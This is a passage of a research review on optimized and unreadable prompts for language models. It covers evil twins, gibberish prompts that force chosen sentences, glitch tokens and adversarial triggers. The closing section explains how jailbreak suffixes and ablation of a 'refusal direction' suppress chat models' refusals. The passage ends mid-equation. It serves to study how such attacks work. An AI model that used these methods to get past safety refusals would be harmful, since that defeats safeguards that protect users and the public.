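Real replies are long, and small differences at each token add up. In five examples that Melamed and colleagues print, the twins scored between 1.6 and 4.4. For comparison, they showed the 100 replies to GPT-4, a leading chat model of 2023, and asked it to guess the prompt. Its guesses were sensible English but scored between 12.9 and 19.4. A score of 4.4 means that a typical reply to the original prompt is about 80 times less probable under the twin, a small difference if spread over a hundred tokens. At 12.9, the reply is about 400,000 times less probable under GPT-4's guess.

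The comparison favours the twins somewhat, because GPT-4 never saw the original prompt and couldn't check its guess against the model's probabilities. The search also did better when it started from readable English. It beat GPT-4's guess on 92 of 100 prompts when it started from that guess, but on only 54 when it started from arbitrary tokens.

Melamed and colleagues gave 100 twins made for Vicuna-7B to 14 models, and had GPT-4 judge whether each reply answered the original prompt. Vicuna-7B's replies got the top mark for 71 twins, Gemini Pro's for 75, GPT-4's for 62 and Claude 3 Haiku's for 36. This test was much looser than the KL divergence, because a reply could differ in every word and still answer the question. Within Pythia, a family of models trained on identical data, twins made for large models worked well on small ones, but twins made for small models worked less well on large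 ones.

### Gibberish that produces a chosen sentence

A related experiment starts from target texts instead of ordinary prompts. In *Talking Nonsense*, Cherepanova and Zou (2024) picked 800 texts, including opening sentences from Wikipedia, news headlines and lines from corporate emails. For each text, they used GCG to search for a 20-token prompt, which they call LM Babel, that would make a model write out the text exactly. The search succeeded for 66% of the Wikipedia sentences with Vicuna-7B and 40% with LLaMA2-7B, but for only 35% and 20% of the email lines, respectively.

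The length of the target text made the largest difference. For targets of up to 10 tokens, the success rate was 91% with Vicuna-7B and 71% with LLaMA2-7B. For targets of more than 22 tokens, it fell below 20% and 10% respectively. Cherepanova and Zou suggest that the gibberish mainly influences the first few tokens of the reply, after which the model increasingly continues its own text. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable a language model finds a text, also seemed to matter. The collections with the lowest average perplexity were the easiest to reproduce, although there was no clear trend among individual sentences. The method succeeded less than 3% of the time when the targets were random strings of tokens, so the prompt apparently has to lead the model to something it could plausibly write anyway.

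When the search succeeds, the Babel prompt can work better than a plain request. LLaMA2-7B assigned each token of a Wikipedia sentence a typical probability of about 55% when given the Babel prompt, compared with about 15% when given "Repeat this sentence:" followed by the sentence itself. For Vicuna-7B, the plain request worked better, perhaps because its makers had trained it more heavily to follow instructions.

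Babel prompts are also fragile. Removing or replacing one token broke more than 70% of them, and removing the punctuation broke 97%. However, Cherepanova and Zou counted only exact reproduction as success, and some of the failures were close. For a target describing an album called *Moskva* by a Russian pop group, the model wrote the same opening words but credited the album to a different Russian band. An ordinary prompt would often fail such a strict test too, so this fragility doesn't show that Babel prompts have nothing to do with meaning. In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) cut both natural and optimized prompts down to their necessary tokens and then shuffled them. Almost nothing of the original continuation survived in either case.

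### Unreadable versions of ordinary sentences

*Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (Duan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) makes the most ambitious claim, that strings resembling noise can contain features that many models share and can learn from. The title alludes to a similar argument about images by Ilyas and colleagues.

Duan and colleagues required that a model be able to translate the string back. For an ordinary sentence $S$, they looked for the string $x$ that maximises

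$$\sum_{M}\sum_{t} \log P_M(S \mid x, t),$$

where $M$ runs over two models, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, and $t$ over instructions such as a request to turn the string into natural language. The search starts with the words of $S$ in random order, with exclamation marks scattered among them, and then swaps tokens as GCG does.

To test whether models could use these strings, the researchers made two sets of questions. SynContextQA contains 100 invented facts, mostly about companies that don't exist, so that a model can't answer from memory. SimGSM8K contains 100 easy arithmetic word problems. The researchers gave models the facts and problems in unreadable form but asked the questions about them in plain English. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. "Shuffled" is the original text with its words out of order, which is where the search starts.

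| Model | Facts: original | Facts: shuffled | Facts: unreadable | Arithmetic: original | Arithmetic: shuffled | Arithmetic: unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (used in the search) | 89 | 55 | 93 | 85 | 20 | 42 |
| Vicuna-7B (used in the search) | 96 | 40 | 86 | 63 | 12 | 20 |
| Llama-3-8B | 99 | 29 | 63 | 58 | 18 | 50 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98 | 35 | 65 | 97 | 21 | 41 |
| Llama-3-70B | 97 | 73 | 93 | 100 | 38 | 75 |
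| GPT-3.5-turbo | 98 | 73 | 93 | 91 | 32 | 53 |
| GPT-4o | 98 | 61 | 88 | 95 | 25 | 53 |

The five models not used in the search averaged 80% on the unreadable facts and 54% on the unreadable arithmetic. These scores are better evidence of meaning than an evil twin's low KL divergence, because the strings supported answers to questions that the search never used, while an evil twin only has to reproduce replies that the search has already sampled.

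In the table's shuffled columns, the same five models averaged only 54% and 27%, even though a shuffled text contains every word of the original. The search therefore did more than preserve some keywords. It may have restored some of the groupings that shuffling destroyed, such as which number belongs to which noun. Duan and colleagues don't isolate this effect. A search that could only rearrange the original words would show how much of the gain comes from order.

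### Training on unreadable instructions

Duan and colleagues then asked whether a model could learn from such strings. They took LIMA, a set of 1,000 carefully written instructions and answers used to turn a raw language model into an assistant. Many of the instructions were too long for the search, so they first had GPT-4 shorten them. They then replaced each shortened instruction with an unreadable version and left the answer in plain English. They fine-tuned three models on these pairs and identical copies of the three on the shortened originals.

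AlpacaEval 2.0 is a standard test in which GPT-4o compares two models' replies to ordinary requests. A win rate of 50% would mean the two kinds of training were equally good. When tuned on unreadable instructions, Llama-3-8B won 49.78% of comparisons, Gemma-2-9B won 47.13% and Llama-3-70B won 52.22%.

A model can learn a lot from the answers alone, so those figures don't prove that the models understood the instructions. To check this, Duan and colleagues trained one set of control models on the answers without instructions and another with random tokens in place of the instructions. The next table gives the overall scores on MixEval, a broad collection of questions with known answers.

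| Instructions during fine-tuning | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortened originals | 55.7% | 60.5% | 76.0% |
| Unreadable versions | 54.7% | 60.5% | 74.8% |
| None | 51.6% | 58.2% | 63.1% |
| Random tokens | 49.9% | 52.6% | 62.7% |

Instructions of any kind did little for the two smaller models. Compared with no instructions, readable ones raised Llama-3-8B's score by only 4.1 points and Gemma-2-9B's by 2.3. On the multiple-choice part of MixEval, Llama-3-8B did best with no instructions. A near tie between readable and unreadable instructions on these models is therefore weak evidence that the two work equally well. Llama-3-70B provides stronger evidence, because readable instructions raised its score by 12.9 points and unreadable ones by 11.7, about nine-tenths as much.

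To test whether the strings have regularities of their own, the researchers fine-tuned four models on unreadable arithmetic problems and tested them on new unreadable problems. These models averaged 31.8%, compared with 20.6% for models trained on the readable problems and 14.5% for models trained on only the solutions. Training on unreadable text evidently helps with other unreadable text. It was a poor substitute for ordinary arithmetic training, though, and Duan and colleagues suspect that the problems were too long for the search to convert well.

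### Dropping the noise and inferring the rest

Duan and colleagues propose that a model handles these strings in two steps: it discounts the irrelevant tokens, and then it works out how the remaining words fit together. For the first step, they removed one token at a time and measured how far the model's final activation vector moved:

$$I(x_i) = \left\| f(x) - f(x \setminus x_i) \right\|_2.$$

Here $f(x)$ is the last layer's vector at the final position, and $x \setminus x_i$ is the string without token $i$. In Llama-3-8B, removing tokens that also occurred in the original arithmetic problem tended to change the vector most, while removing most of the added tokens changed it little. That fits the proposal, although a large change doesn't show that a token helped the model answer correctly.

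The evidence for the second step is weaker. As the researchers appended the question, the activations for the unreadable and the original text became more alike, with the sharpest change at words relevant to the question. They infer that the question helps the model organise the keywords. This is plausible, since a question about a salary tells the reader what to look for. But in these models a token can't influence the positions before it, so the similarity must increase at later positions, where both inputs contain the same question. Some of this increase would probably appear even if the two texts had nothing in common. Comparing the original with an unrelated text, each followed by the same question, would show how much.

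The researchers also converted activations from the middle of the network into words. In one string, "salary" came before "receives", but the decoded words ended with "receives a salary". The paper's two examples are suggestive, but the decoded text is full of repetitions and neither example is a reconstructed sentence.

### How much of the original wording survives?

Quite a lot of the original prompt survives in the nonsense version. In one SimGSM8K problem, someone collects seven starfish with five arms each and one seastar with fourteen. The unreadable version still contains all three numbers, both animals, "arms" and "collected". Duan and colleagues acknowledge that their method inevitably leaves such words behind. When they started the search without the original words and barred it from using them, the results were much worse. The evil twins in Melamed and colleagues' printed examples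 also keep the original prompt's subject. The twin of a question about aerating soil includes "aerate soil", and the twin of a request about the word "eternity" includes "eternity".

Duan and colleagues tried to show that keywords alone are not enough. They kept only the most influential 70% of each problem's tokens, in their original order. Llama-3-70B solved 24% of these shortened problems, compared with 75% of the unreadable versions. However, their example of a shortened problem omits the number fourteen, which is needed to solve it. The comparison therefore mainly shows that the unreadable versions preserved more of the facts. The shuffled texts are a fairer control because they keep every word.

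The prompts in LM Babel preserve fewer keywords. On average, only about two of a prompt's 20 tokens also occurred in the target text, and prompts with more shared tokens were not significantly more successful. Some prompts instead contained a clue to the kind of text, such as "wiki" for an encyclopedia entry. Surviving keywords therefore explain the strings of Duan and colleagues well but leave much of LM Babel's results unexplained.

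Models can infer much of what a prompt means from a few legible pieces, even without an optimized string. *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) describes tests in which random typing errors made a translation instruction illegible but left the names of the two languages and the sentence to translate intact. The intact text left little doubt about what the user wanted. Models sometimes asked for clarification, but they frequently produced a valid translation.

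More recent models can also write hard-to-read text for one another. In *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked models to compress documents without regard for human readers, using abbreviations, symbols and words from several languages. DeepSeek V4 Pro assigned the resulting text, which the researchers call BabelTele, a much lower probability than the originals, with a perplexity of 109 compared with about 8. University students also answered fewer questions correctly from it than from the ordinary text. In the best case, models kept 99.5% of their accuracy with text 27.9% as long as the original. Accuracy depended heavily on which model wrote the compressed text. Claude answered 94.4% of questions correctly from GPT-5.4's version, almost the same as from the originals, but 76.6% from Kimi's.

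BabelTele shows that a text can be hard for people to read and still convey its meaning to a model. It is weaker evidence about optimized gibberish, because the parts of BabelTele's texts already have meaning. An arrow or a Chinese character may puzzle an English speaker, but it has a conventional meaning they could learn.

### Does the same output imply the same meaning?

A prompt can produce the same behaviour as an ordinary instruction without meaning the same thing. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) had a model write readable instructions about personas, rituals and style, rejected any that used vocabulary from the task, and kept those that worked best. In one test, they looked for prompts that would make a model choose option A on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Prompts on the theme of coming first, which never told the model to pick A, made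 Qwen3.5-27B choose it 99.7% of the time. A direct command to always pick the first answer did so 92.2% of the time.

Batorski and colleagues also tried gibberish, with just enough English to set the format of the answer. It raised accuracy on GPQA to 55.2%, compared with 54.4% for the readable prompts, but made the model choose option A only 56.7% of the time. They conclude that steering a model towards a very specific output requires coherent language. LM Babel is a counterexample, since it makes models write out whole chosen sentences. The results probably differ because Batorski and colleagues had a model write the gibberish and selected the best attempts, while Cherepanova and Zou used gradients to adjust individual tokens.

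A better test of meaning is to change part of the prompt and see whether the output changes to match. Rakotonirina and colleagues replaced single tokens in optimized prompts and examined the roughly 3% of cases in which exactly one word of the continuation changed. The replacement token was closer in meaning to the new word than to the old one 59% of the time, compared with 48% for the token it replaced. At least in these cases, parts of the prompt contribute some of their own meaning to the output, though the effect is modest.

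### Does the same output require the same processing?

If "the same processing" means identical activations, a twin never achieves it. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that two different prompts almost surely give different vectors at the last token. The proof assumes a standard transformer with randomly chosen starting weights and smooth components. If $r(s)$ is the vector for prompt $s$, then with probability one

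$$s \neq s' \;\Rightarrow\; r(s) \neq r(s').$$

Billions of comparisons in six models turned up no exceptions. But the theorem applies equally to two ordinary paraphrases, and it allows the vectors to be extremely close. It rules out a nonsense prompt producing exactly the same internal vectors as an ordinary one, but it doesn't show how differently the model processes the two.

In *Unnatural language processing*, Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023) compared which units in the MLP layers became active when human and machine-made prompts asked for the same facts, such as the continent an island belongs to. On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlap ranged from 33 to 66 between prompts of the same type and from 13 to 26 between types. Human prompts with greater overlap led to the same answer more often, with correlations of 0.60 and 0.66 in the two models studied. Between human prompts and optimized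 text, the correlations were only 0.13 and 0.01. A machine-made prompt could therefore lead to the same answer as a human one without activating many of the same units.

Both models were small even for 2023, and the overlap between types was greater in the larger one, so the gap may be narrower in current systems. But Melamed and colleagues' probes also separated twins from natural prompts in later models. Prompts that are processed differently could still share a meaning. An English sentence and its French translation also begin as different tokens and must activate some different units. To show that a twin and its original share a meaning inside the model, researchers would have to find the activations that represent the request, transfer them from one prompt's computation to the other's, and check that the model still responds appropriately to new questions.

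## Which tokens do the work, and are they quirks of the training data?

A nonsense prompt's effect may come from only some of its tokens. If those are mostly ordinary words, the prompt is less strange than it looks, but if they are oddities of the vocabulary, the effect may be an artifact that cleaner training data would remove. The most direct way to identify which tokens matter is to delete them one at a time and measure how much the output changes.

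### Removing one token at a time

Melamed and colleagues did this in their 2025 study of how models process evil twins. For a prompt $p$, they define the influence of token $i$ as

$$s_i = d_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, p_{-i}),$$

where $p_{-i}$ is the prompt without that token and the divergence is the one that measures how well a twin matches its original. A score of zero means that removing the token changed nothing.

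Twins usually contain word fragments, which are hard to interpret, so the researchers also trained a small model on simple children's stories with a vocabulary of whole words. One ordinary prompt was "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass." Its most influential token was the full stop, with a score of 14.80, followed by "Tom" (7.65) and "played" (2.13). Its twin consisted of 19 unrelated words and a full stop. In the twin, the full stop scored 16.23, "Bee" 2.75 and "dancers" 0.74. These scores mean that removing the full stop made a typical reply about 11 million times less probable, while removing "dancers" only roughly halved its probability. The twin also contained "Tom", left over from the original, but removing it mattered less than removing "dancers".

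In seventeen other models, with up to 3 billion parameters, one token also had far more influence than the rest. In base models, which have had no chat training, that token was most often punctuation. Nouns were the most common at every lower rank of influence.

A large effect at the end of the prompt is expected, because the model computes the first token of its reply from the vector at the last position. Without a full stop, the model may also continue the prompt's last sentence before starting a new one, so some of the score probably reflects where the reply begins rather than what it is about. Natural prompts depended on punctuation and nouns in the same way.

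Deleting a single token can also mislead, because if two tokens have the same effect, each looks unnecessary while the other is still there. Rakotonirina and colleagues therefore kept deleting tokens for as long as the model produced exactly the same continuation. They began with 208 ten-token prompts for Pythia-6.9B and could shorten 73.2% of them, by 2.6 tokens on average. Digits, punctuation, code fragments and similar tokens made up 46.6% of the deleted tokens but only 24.1% of those that remained, so the strangest parts of a prompt were often the least necessary. For five other models, they could shorten between 27% and 86% of prompts. The lowest figure came from the only one trained to follow instructions, which may mean that prompts optimized for chat models contain fewer unnecessary tokens.

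Overall, about a fifth of the tokens in the Pythia prompts were removable. This is roughly consistent with the LM Babel results, where more than 70% of prompts stopped working after losing one token.

The researchers then tried 10,000 common tokens in each remaining position. About three-quarters of the tokens had at least one substitute that left the continuation unchanged. The median token had 15 substitutes, but the average was 303 because a minority could be replaced by almost anything. Rakotonirina and colleagues call these tokens fillers, because the position has to be occupied but it hardly matters by what. Tokens with few substitutes behaved more like keywords. For instance, "Irish" could replace "Ireland", and "Iran" could replace "Tehran".

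The last token could almost never be changed, and it was often the most natural part of the prompt. Most pairs of neighbouring tokens inside the prompts never occur in the Pile, the text collection used to train Pythia. But the prompt's last token and the reply's first token formed a pair about as common there as pairs in ordinary writing. The search had apparently found a last token that leads naturally into the reply and surrounded it with tokens that roughly hint at the reply.

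Ordinary prompts have much the same structure. In Wikipedia passages averaging 39 tokens, the researchers could delete 61% of the tokens without changing the continuation, often leaving text that read like a telegram. The last token mattered even more than in the optimized prompts.

People can also recognise some of this structure once they have seen how the model continues a prompt. The four researchers looked at each prompt with its continuation and marked the tokens they thought important. The median number of substitutes was 2 for the marked tokens and 15 for the others. But the researchers could see the continuations and had studied these prompts for months, so this is little evidence about whether a stranger could predict what a prompt will do.

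### Are rare tokens responsible?

Melamed and colleagues found that optimized prompts use rarer tokens than natural ones. They could check this for the story model and for Pythia-1.4B, because the training text of both was available. They also measured how evenly the prompts use their tokens, with a quantity called normalized entropy:

$$H_{\mathrm{norm}} = \frac{-\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \ln p_i}{\ln n}.$$

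Here $p_i$ is the share of token $i$ and $n$ is the number of different tokens. If every token is equally common, the result is 1. Four tokens with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 0.68, while shares of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 give 0.96. Token shares in natural language are uneven because a few words such as "the" account for a large part of any text.

| Model | Ordinary prompts | Optimized prompts |
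|---|---|---|
| Story model | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.80 | 0.93 |

The researchers suggest that training may leave rare tokens poorly adjusted, which would give the search a stronger signal to follow. Another explanation is that most entries in a vocabulary are rare, so a search that ignores frequency will mostly land on rare ones. A random draw from the vocabulary would score close to 1, so one would have to compare the search's choices with such a draw to show that it favours rare tokens.

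Even if the search favours rare tokens, the prompt's effect may not depend on them. In the story model's examples, the most influential token was a full stop or an exclamation mark, both of which are common. And when Melamed and colleagues restricted the search to common English tokens in their earlier study, the twins matched their originals about as well as without the restriction.

### Do optimized prompts use a separate part of the network?

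To compare the two kinds of prompt inside the network, Melamed and colleagues took the activations at the last token. For each layer, they averaged them over natural prompts and over optimized prompts, and calculated the difference in every dimension $j$:

$$\Delta_j = \bar h_j^{\,\text{natural}} - \bar h_j^{\,\text{optimized}}.$$

The probes remained accurate even when they used only the few dimensions with the largest differences. In control tests, they scored close to chance when separating natural prompts from other natural prompts or from randomly generated ones. The result for random prompts is odd, because random strings should be easy to distinguish from English, and it is worth repeating before anyone builds on it. Taken at face value, it means that the probes detect something the search introduces, not just disorder.

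Setting these dimensions to zero harmed both kinds of prompt about equally in most layers, though not in the first and last layers of some models. For both kinds, it changed the ten most likely next tokens much more than setting random dimensions to zero did.

This is evidence against a channel used only for gibberish, but it doesn't show that the model processes both kinds of prompt in the same way, because setting activations to zero is a crude intervention. Suppose a dimension averages 2 for natural prompts and 5 for optimized ones. Zero is abnormal for both, so it could damage both, whatever the effect of the extra 3. A sharper test would lower the value from 5 to 2 in the optimized prompts. If they stopped working, the difference would be part of how they work; otherwise, it would be a by-product of strange text.

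The researchers also converted the last token's vector into next-token probabilities after every layer, a step the model normally performs only after the last one. In chat models, a twin and its original gave similar results in the early layers, less similar ones in the middle, and similar ones again in the last few. The output matrix used for this conversion is made for the final layer, so the results from the middle layers may be unreliable. But the late convergence suggests that the model can compute similar outputs in somewhat different ways.

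Kervadec and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that the model has a distinct pathway for unnatural language, because human and machine-made prompts activate few of the same units. They too found that a linear classifier could separate the types of prompt at any layer. They then looked for units that were typical of one type and strongly influenced the output, as measured by gradients, and checked which words in Wikipedia text activated them. In the smaller of their two models, the units typical of human prompts responded to well-formed words such as "noticed" and "really", while those typical of machine-made prompts responded largely to programming terms, numbers and punctuation.

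That contrast rests on very few units. Only 4 units in each model met the criteria for machine-made text, while 14 in one model and 6 in the other met them for human prompts. In the larger model, the units for machine-made text also responded to many more regular words. Nobody switched the units off to see whether the prompts stopped working. Both studies found that optimized prompts produce different activity inside the model, but neither shows that this difference makes the prompts work.

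In a more decisive control, Kervadec and colleagues ran the same search on three untrained copies of the larger model, with random weights. The resulting prompts retrieved the right fact 0% of the time for nearly every type of question. So such prompts depend on something the model learned, not on the transformer's design alone, though what it learned may be a quirk of its training data.

### Shortcuts learned from a dataset

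The clearest accidents of this kind are the SNLI trigger words that Wallace and colleagues traced to their links with particular labels in the dataset. Six of the ten triggers for "contradiction" were negative words or words about sleep. These links may have arisen because a person asked to write a sentence that contradicts a photo caption can simply deny that anyone is there, or write that everyone is asleep.

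The strength of the link varied by label. The table shows how many of each label's ten triggers ranked in the top 5% of all words by PMI, the measure of how often a word and a label occur together.

| Label the trigger pushes towards | Triggers in the top 5% by PMI |
|---|---|
| Contradiction | 10 of 10 |
| Neutral | 8 of 10 |
| Entailment (the sentence follows) | 5 of 10 |

The match is weakest for entailment, the label that the attack mostly failed to produce. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models relied on a different shortcut for this label, predicting entailment when two sentences had many words in common. A single fixed word can't increase the overlap for every pair of sentences. If they are right, shortcuts in the data explain the attack's failures as well as its successes.

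In the reading test SQuAD, the triggers worked more like a template. The search had built one to make the model answer every "where" question with "new york". Replacing only "new york" with "los angeles" produced a trigger that succeeded on 49.2% of the questions, slightly more than the original. Token order mattered, but for "who", "when" and "where" questions, the best of ten random shuffles worked nearly as well as the original order. Deleting any token weakened the trigger on the model it was built to attack, but the trigger worked better on another model without several of them, so the triggers exploited both a shared weakness and quirks of one network.

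These were small models from 2019, each trained on one dataset for one task. Current language models are trained on so much text that no one could list their shortcuts in the same way. Even in 2019, the nonsensical sequence that the search found for the text generator GPT-2 had no comparable statistical explanation.

In *FlipJev*, Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026) studied Jev, a commercial language model that returns a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text. Their search found short suffixes that, when added to a document, changed a correct "yes" to "no", for example on whether a news item was about sport. The suffixes contained recognisable words, usually including a word for the wrong answer. They may have worked through their meaning, as instructions or claims, or because Jev responded to certain words in a certain arrangement, whatever they meant. The researchers tested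 this by changing the suffixes and trying them on documents that the search had not used.

| Change | Correct answers that flipped |
|---|---|
| None | 46% |
| Answer word replaced by its opposite | 3% |
| Answer word deleted | 0% |
| One neutral word deleted | 4% |
| Tokens shuffled | 0% |
| Notice to ignore embedded instructions added to the question | 59% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the suffixes act as surface patterns, but some rows support this better than others. Changing the answer word and shuffling are weaker tests, because either would also disrupt a real instruction. The result of removing a neutral word that requests nothing is stronger evidence, as is the fact that plain commands to answer "no" never worked. On five of the nine datasets, the suffixes also flipped the answer to a yes-or-no statement but left the answer correct in all 150 documents when Jev had to choose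 between the same two options. An instruction in the document should have affected both.

The evidence is less clear on the other four datasets, where the notice reduced the number of flipped documents from 42 to 7, as we would expect if the suffixes worked partly as instructions. The overall rise to 59% came from the other five datasets, where the notice happened to contain words that completed the pattern. The researchers think the answer word determines which way the decision moves, so even a surface pattern can have a meaningful part.

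### Tokens the model hardly ever saw

Some quirks come from the model's vocabulary, its list of tokens. Developers usually build this list before training the model, and often from different text. The standard method, byte-pair encoding, starts from single bytes or characters and repeatedly merges neighbours that often occur together. If a username appears thousands of times in the text used to build the list, it can become a token of its own. If the developers then leave that text out of the training data, the model has a token it has never learned to use.

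Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins drew attention to "glitch tokens" in a 2023 post named after one of them, "SolidGoldMagikarp". When a prompt contains one, a model may be unable to repeat it, produce garbled text, or respond as if it had read something else. Land and Bartolo (2024) showed in *Fishing for Magikarp* how to find these tokens automatically from a model's weights.

Their method uses the fact that training adjusts a token's input embedding only when the token appears. Many developers also apply weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step. If $\epsilon$ is the fraction lost per step, the embedding of a token that never appears is, after $t$ steps,

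$$e_t = (1-\epsilon)^t\, e_0.$$

With $\epsilon$ at one in 100,000, less than 1% of the original embedding remains after 500,000 steps, so an unusually short embedding is a sign of an under-trained token. This test doesn't work for models that use one table for both input and output. For those models, Land and Bartolo compare each token's output embedding with the average for tokens known to be unused, because training pushes all tokens that are never the right answer in a similar direction.

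The researchers then prompted the model to repeat the most suspicious 2% of tokens, and counted a token as confirmed if its probability stayed below 1%. To check how much they missed by testing only those tokens, they tested nearly the whole vocabulary of one model, OLMo. It failed to repeat 191 tokens, and 175 of those were among the 2% that the method had flagged.

| Model | Tokens in vocabulary | Tested | Confirmed as under-trained |
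|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 999 | 67 |
| GPT-J 6B (GPT-2's token list, different training data) | 50,400 | 999 | 200 |
| Pythia 6.7B | 50,277 | 993 | 14 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B (Pythia's token list, different training data) | 50,280 | 993 | 178 |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,966 | 2,450 |

Models that borrow another model's token list tend to have more under-trained tokens. For example, "SolidGoldMagikarp" was a confirmed case in GPT-J but not in GPT-2. Land and Bartolo traced several Swiss German tokens in the code model StarCoder2 to a single file, a list of solutions to a word game. In most of the models tested, all from 2024 or earlier, under-trained tokens made up between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary. That share depends more on how developers matched token lists to data than on a model's size or ability.

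Glitch tokens are artifacts in the strictest sense, but they don't explain unreadable prompts in general. Pythia had 14 confirmed glitch tokens among more than 50,000 tokens, so a random ten-token prompt would contain one about once in 360 tries. Yet optimized prompts work on Pythia, which several of the studies above used. The tokens in these prompts may be rare, but a rare token can still have occurred thousands of times in training.

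Under-training is a matter of degree. In OLMo, the length of a token's embedding tracked how often the token had appeared in training, across the whole range of frequencies. Many rare tokens may therefore be somewhat under-trained without failing the repetition test, and Melamed and colleagues' suggestion could still be partly right. One could test this by ranking the vocabulary by Land and Bartolo's measure, removing the most under-trained tokens from the search, and seeing whether the optimized prompts get worse. Unlike an optimized prompt, which makes the model produce something specific, a glitch token usually makes output go wrong in ways nobody chose.

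### Bugs that induce features

*Between the Bars* (2024) describes adversarial suffixes found by gradient search as bugs that induce features, a description that allows for both accidents and real features.

The optimized suffixes are bugs because they lie far outside the text a model normally processes, even compared with strings of very similar meaning. Clustering, which groups examples without labels, was enough to separate the suffixes from those strings. According to a reader's notes on *Between the Bars*, the comparison strings came from replacing each token in a suffix with its nearest neighbour. If so, these strings were gibberish too, and the suffixes stood out for some reason other than their broken grammar.

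The case for features is that the suffixes are similar in meaning to the text they lead the model to write. Without training the models further, the researchers could also make them easier or harder to jailbreak, and could produce the forbidden behaviour with no suffix.

The two halves are compatible because "bug" describes the string and how it starts to take effect, while "feature" describes what it sets off inside the model. The SQuAD triggers are a small-scale example. No one would write a paragraph that repeats "where" several times around the name of a city, and some of the tokens worked only because of quirks in one network. But the trigger exploited the sensible rule that a "where" question calls for a place. Optimized prompts for language models may work similarly. Their filler tokens mean nothing, and their activations distinguish them from ordinary text, but the last token leads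 naturally into the reply, and the model then continues as it would with any text.

The resemblance in meaning is weaker evidence than the steering result. A search for tokens that make a given text more likely will tend to find words associated with that text, whether or not the model represents the whole string as a request for it. Steering shows that a change in activations can produce the behaviour without the string, but it doesn't show whether the string works through the same change.

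## Do adversarial suffixes work by suppressing a refusal direction?

Refusal is a good behaviour for testing whether an unreadable string changes a model in a way that researchers can reproduce by editing its activations. Refusals are easy to count, and a single direction in a chat model's activations seems to control them. If an adversarial suffix works by lowering the activations along that direction, it acts on a mechanism the model normally uses to refuse, even though the suffix's particular tokens may be arbitrary.

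In 2024, researchers reported a refusal direction in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and measured how one adversarial suffix affected it. Later work has questioned what the direction represents and whether one direction is enough to explain refusal.

### Computing and testing the direction

The 2024 group used a method called difference in means. They gave a model harmful and harmless requests, recorded the residual stream at one layer and one token position, averaged each set, and subtracted one average from the other. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, write this as

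$$v = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harm}}|}\sum_{p \in D_{\text{harm}}} x(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{safe}}|}\sum_{p \in D_{\text{safe}}} x(p),$$

where $x(p)$ is the activation vector for prompt $p$. The position is normally one of the chat template tokens, the fixed markers between the user's message and the start of the reply. By then the model has processed the whole request but has not yet produced any of its answer.

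Suppose a model has only two activations. Two harmful requests give $(7, 4)$ and $(5, 6)$, which average $(6, 5)$. Two harmless ones give $(3, 1)$ and $(1, 3)$, which average $(2, 2)$. The refusal direction is the difference between these averages, $(4, 3)$. It has length 5, so the unit vector is $\hat r = (0.8, 0.6)$. The first harmful request has a projection of $5.6 + 2.4 = 8$ on this vector, and the first harmless one has a projection of 3.

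Ablation subtracts the projection:

$$x' = x - \hat r\,\hat r^\top x.$$

For the first harmful request, this gives $(7, 4) - 8 \times (0.8, 0.6) = (0.6, -0.8)$, which has a projection of zero. The opposite test adds the direction to a harmless request. This gives $(3, 1) + (4, 3) = (7, 4)$, the same activations as the harmful request. In a real model the match would not be exact, because thousands of other dimensions would stay the same.

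In all 13 models, removing the direction largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. So refusal depends on this direction, and raising it is enough to cause refusal. Neither conclusion would follow from a probe that merely detected harmful requests.

The direction also seems fairly general. In *Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang et al. (2025) found that a direction computed from prompts in one language worked in others, provided the model had learned to refuse in the original language.

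It is still unclear what the direction represents. The 2024 group named it for what it does, and allowed that it might represent harm or danger, or have no simple interpretation. Harmful and harmless requests also differ in subject and tone, and a difference in means includes those differences too. Wollschläger and colleagues' results suggest that the direction does contain something besides refusal. In Gemma 2 2B, removing it lowered the score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions, from 55.8 to 47.8. Removing a refusal direction found by gradient search lowered the score only to 51.4.

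### What one suffix did to the direction

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" (2024) tested a single adversarial suffix that worked on Qwen 1.8B, a small chat model. The experiment ran 128 harmful requests that the model normally refused, each alone, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. It also ran 128 harmless requests for comparison. Each run was scored by the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and the activations at the last token. This is the projection divided by the length of the activation vector, so it is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

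The similarity was high for the harmful requests alone, but with the adversarial suffix it fell to about the level of the harmless requests. It stayed high with random suffixes, so the drop didn't come simply from adding twenty or so strange tokens to the end of a prompt.

These results don't show that the drop along the refusal direction caused the model to answer. The random suffixes also failed as jailbreaks, so the comparison is between a string that changed the reply and strings that didn't. Since the reply starts from the vector at the last position, almost any successful jailbreak could be expected to lower the reading there, however it works.

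The group's second measurement helps because it concerns an earlier step. Because the residual stream is a running sum, the projection on the refusal direction splits into separate contributions:

$$\hat r^\top h = \hat r^\top e + \sum_{k} \hat r^\top a_k + \sum_{\ell} \hat r^\top m_\ell,$$

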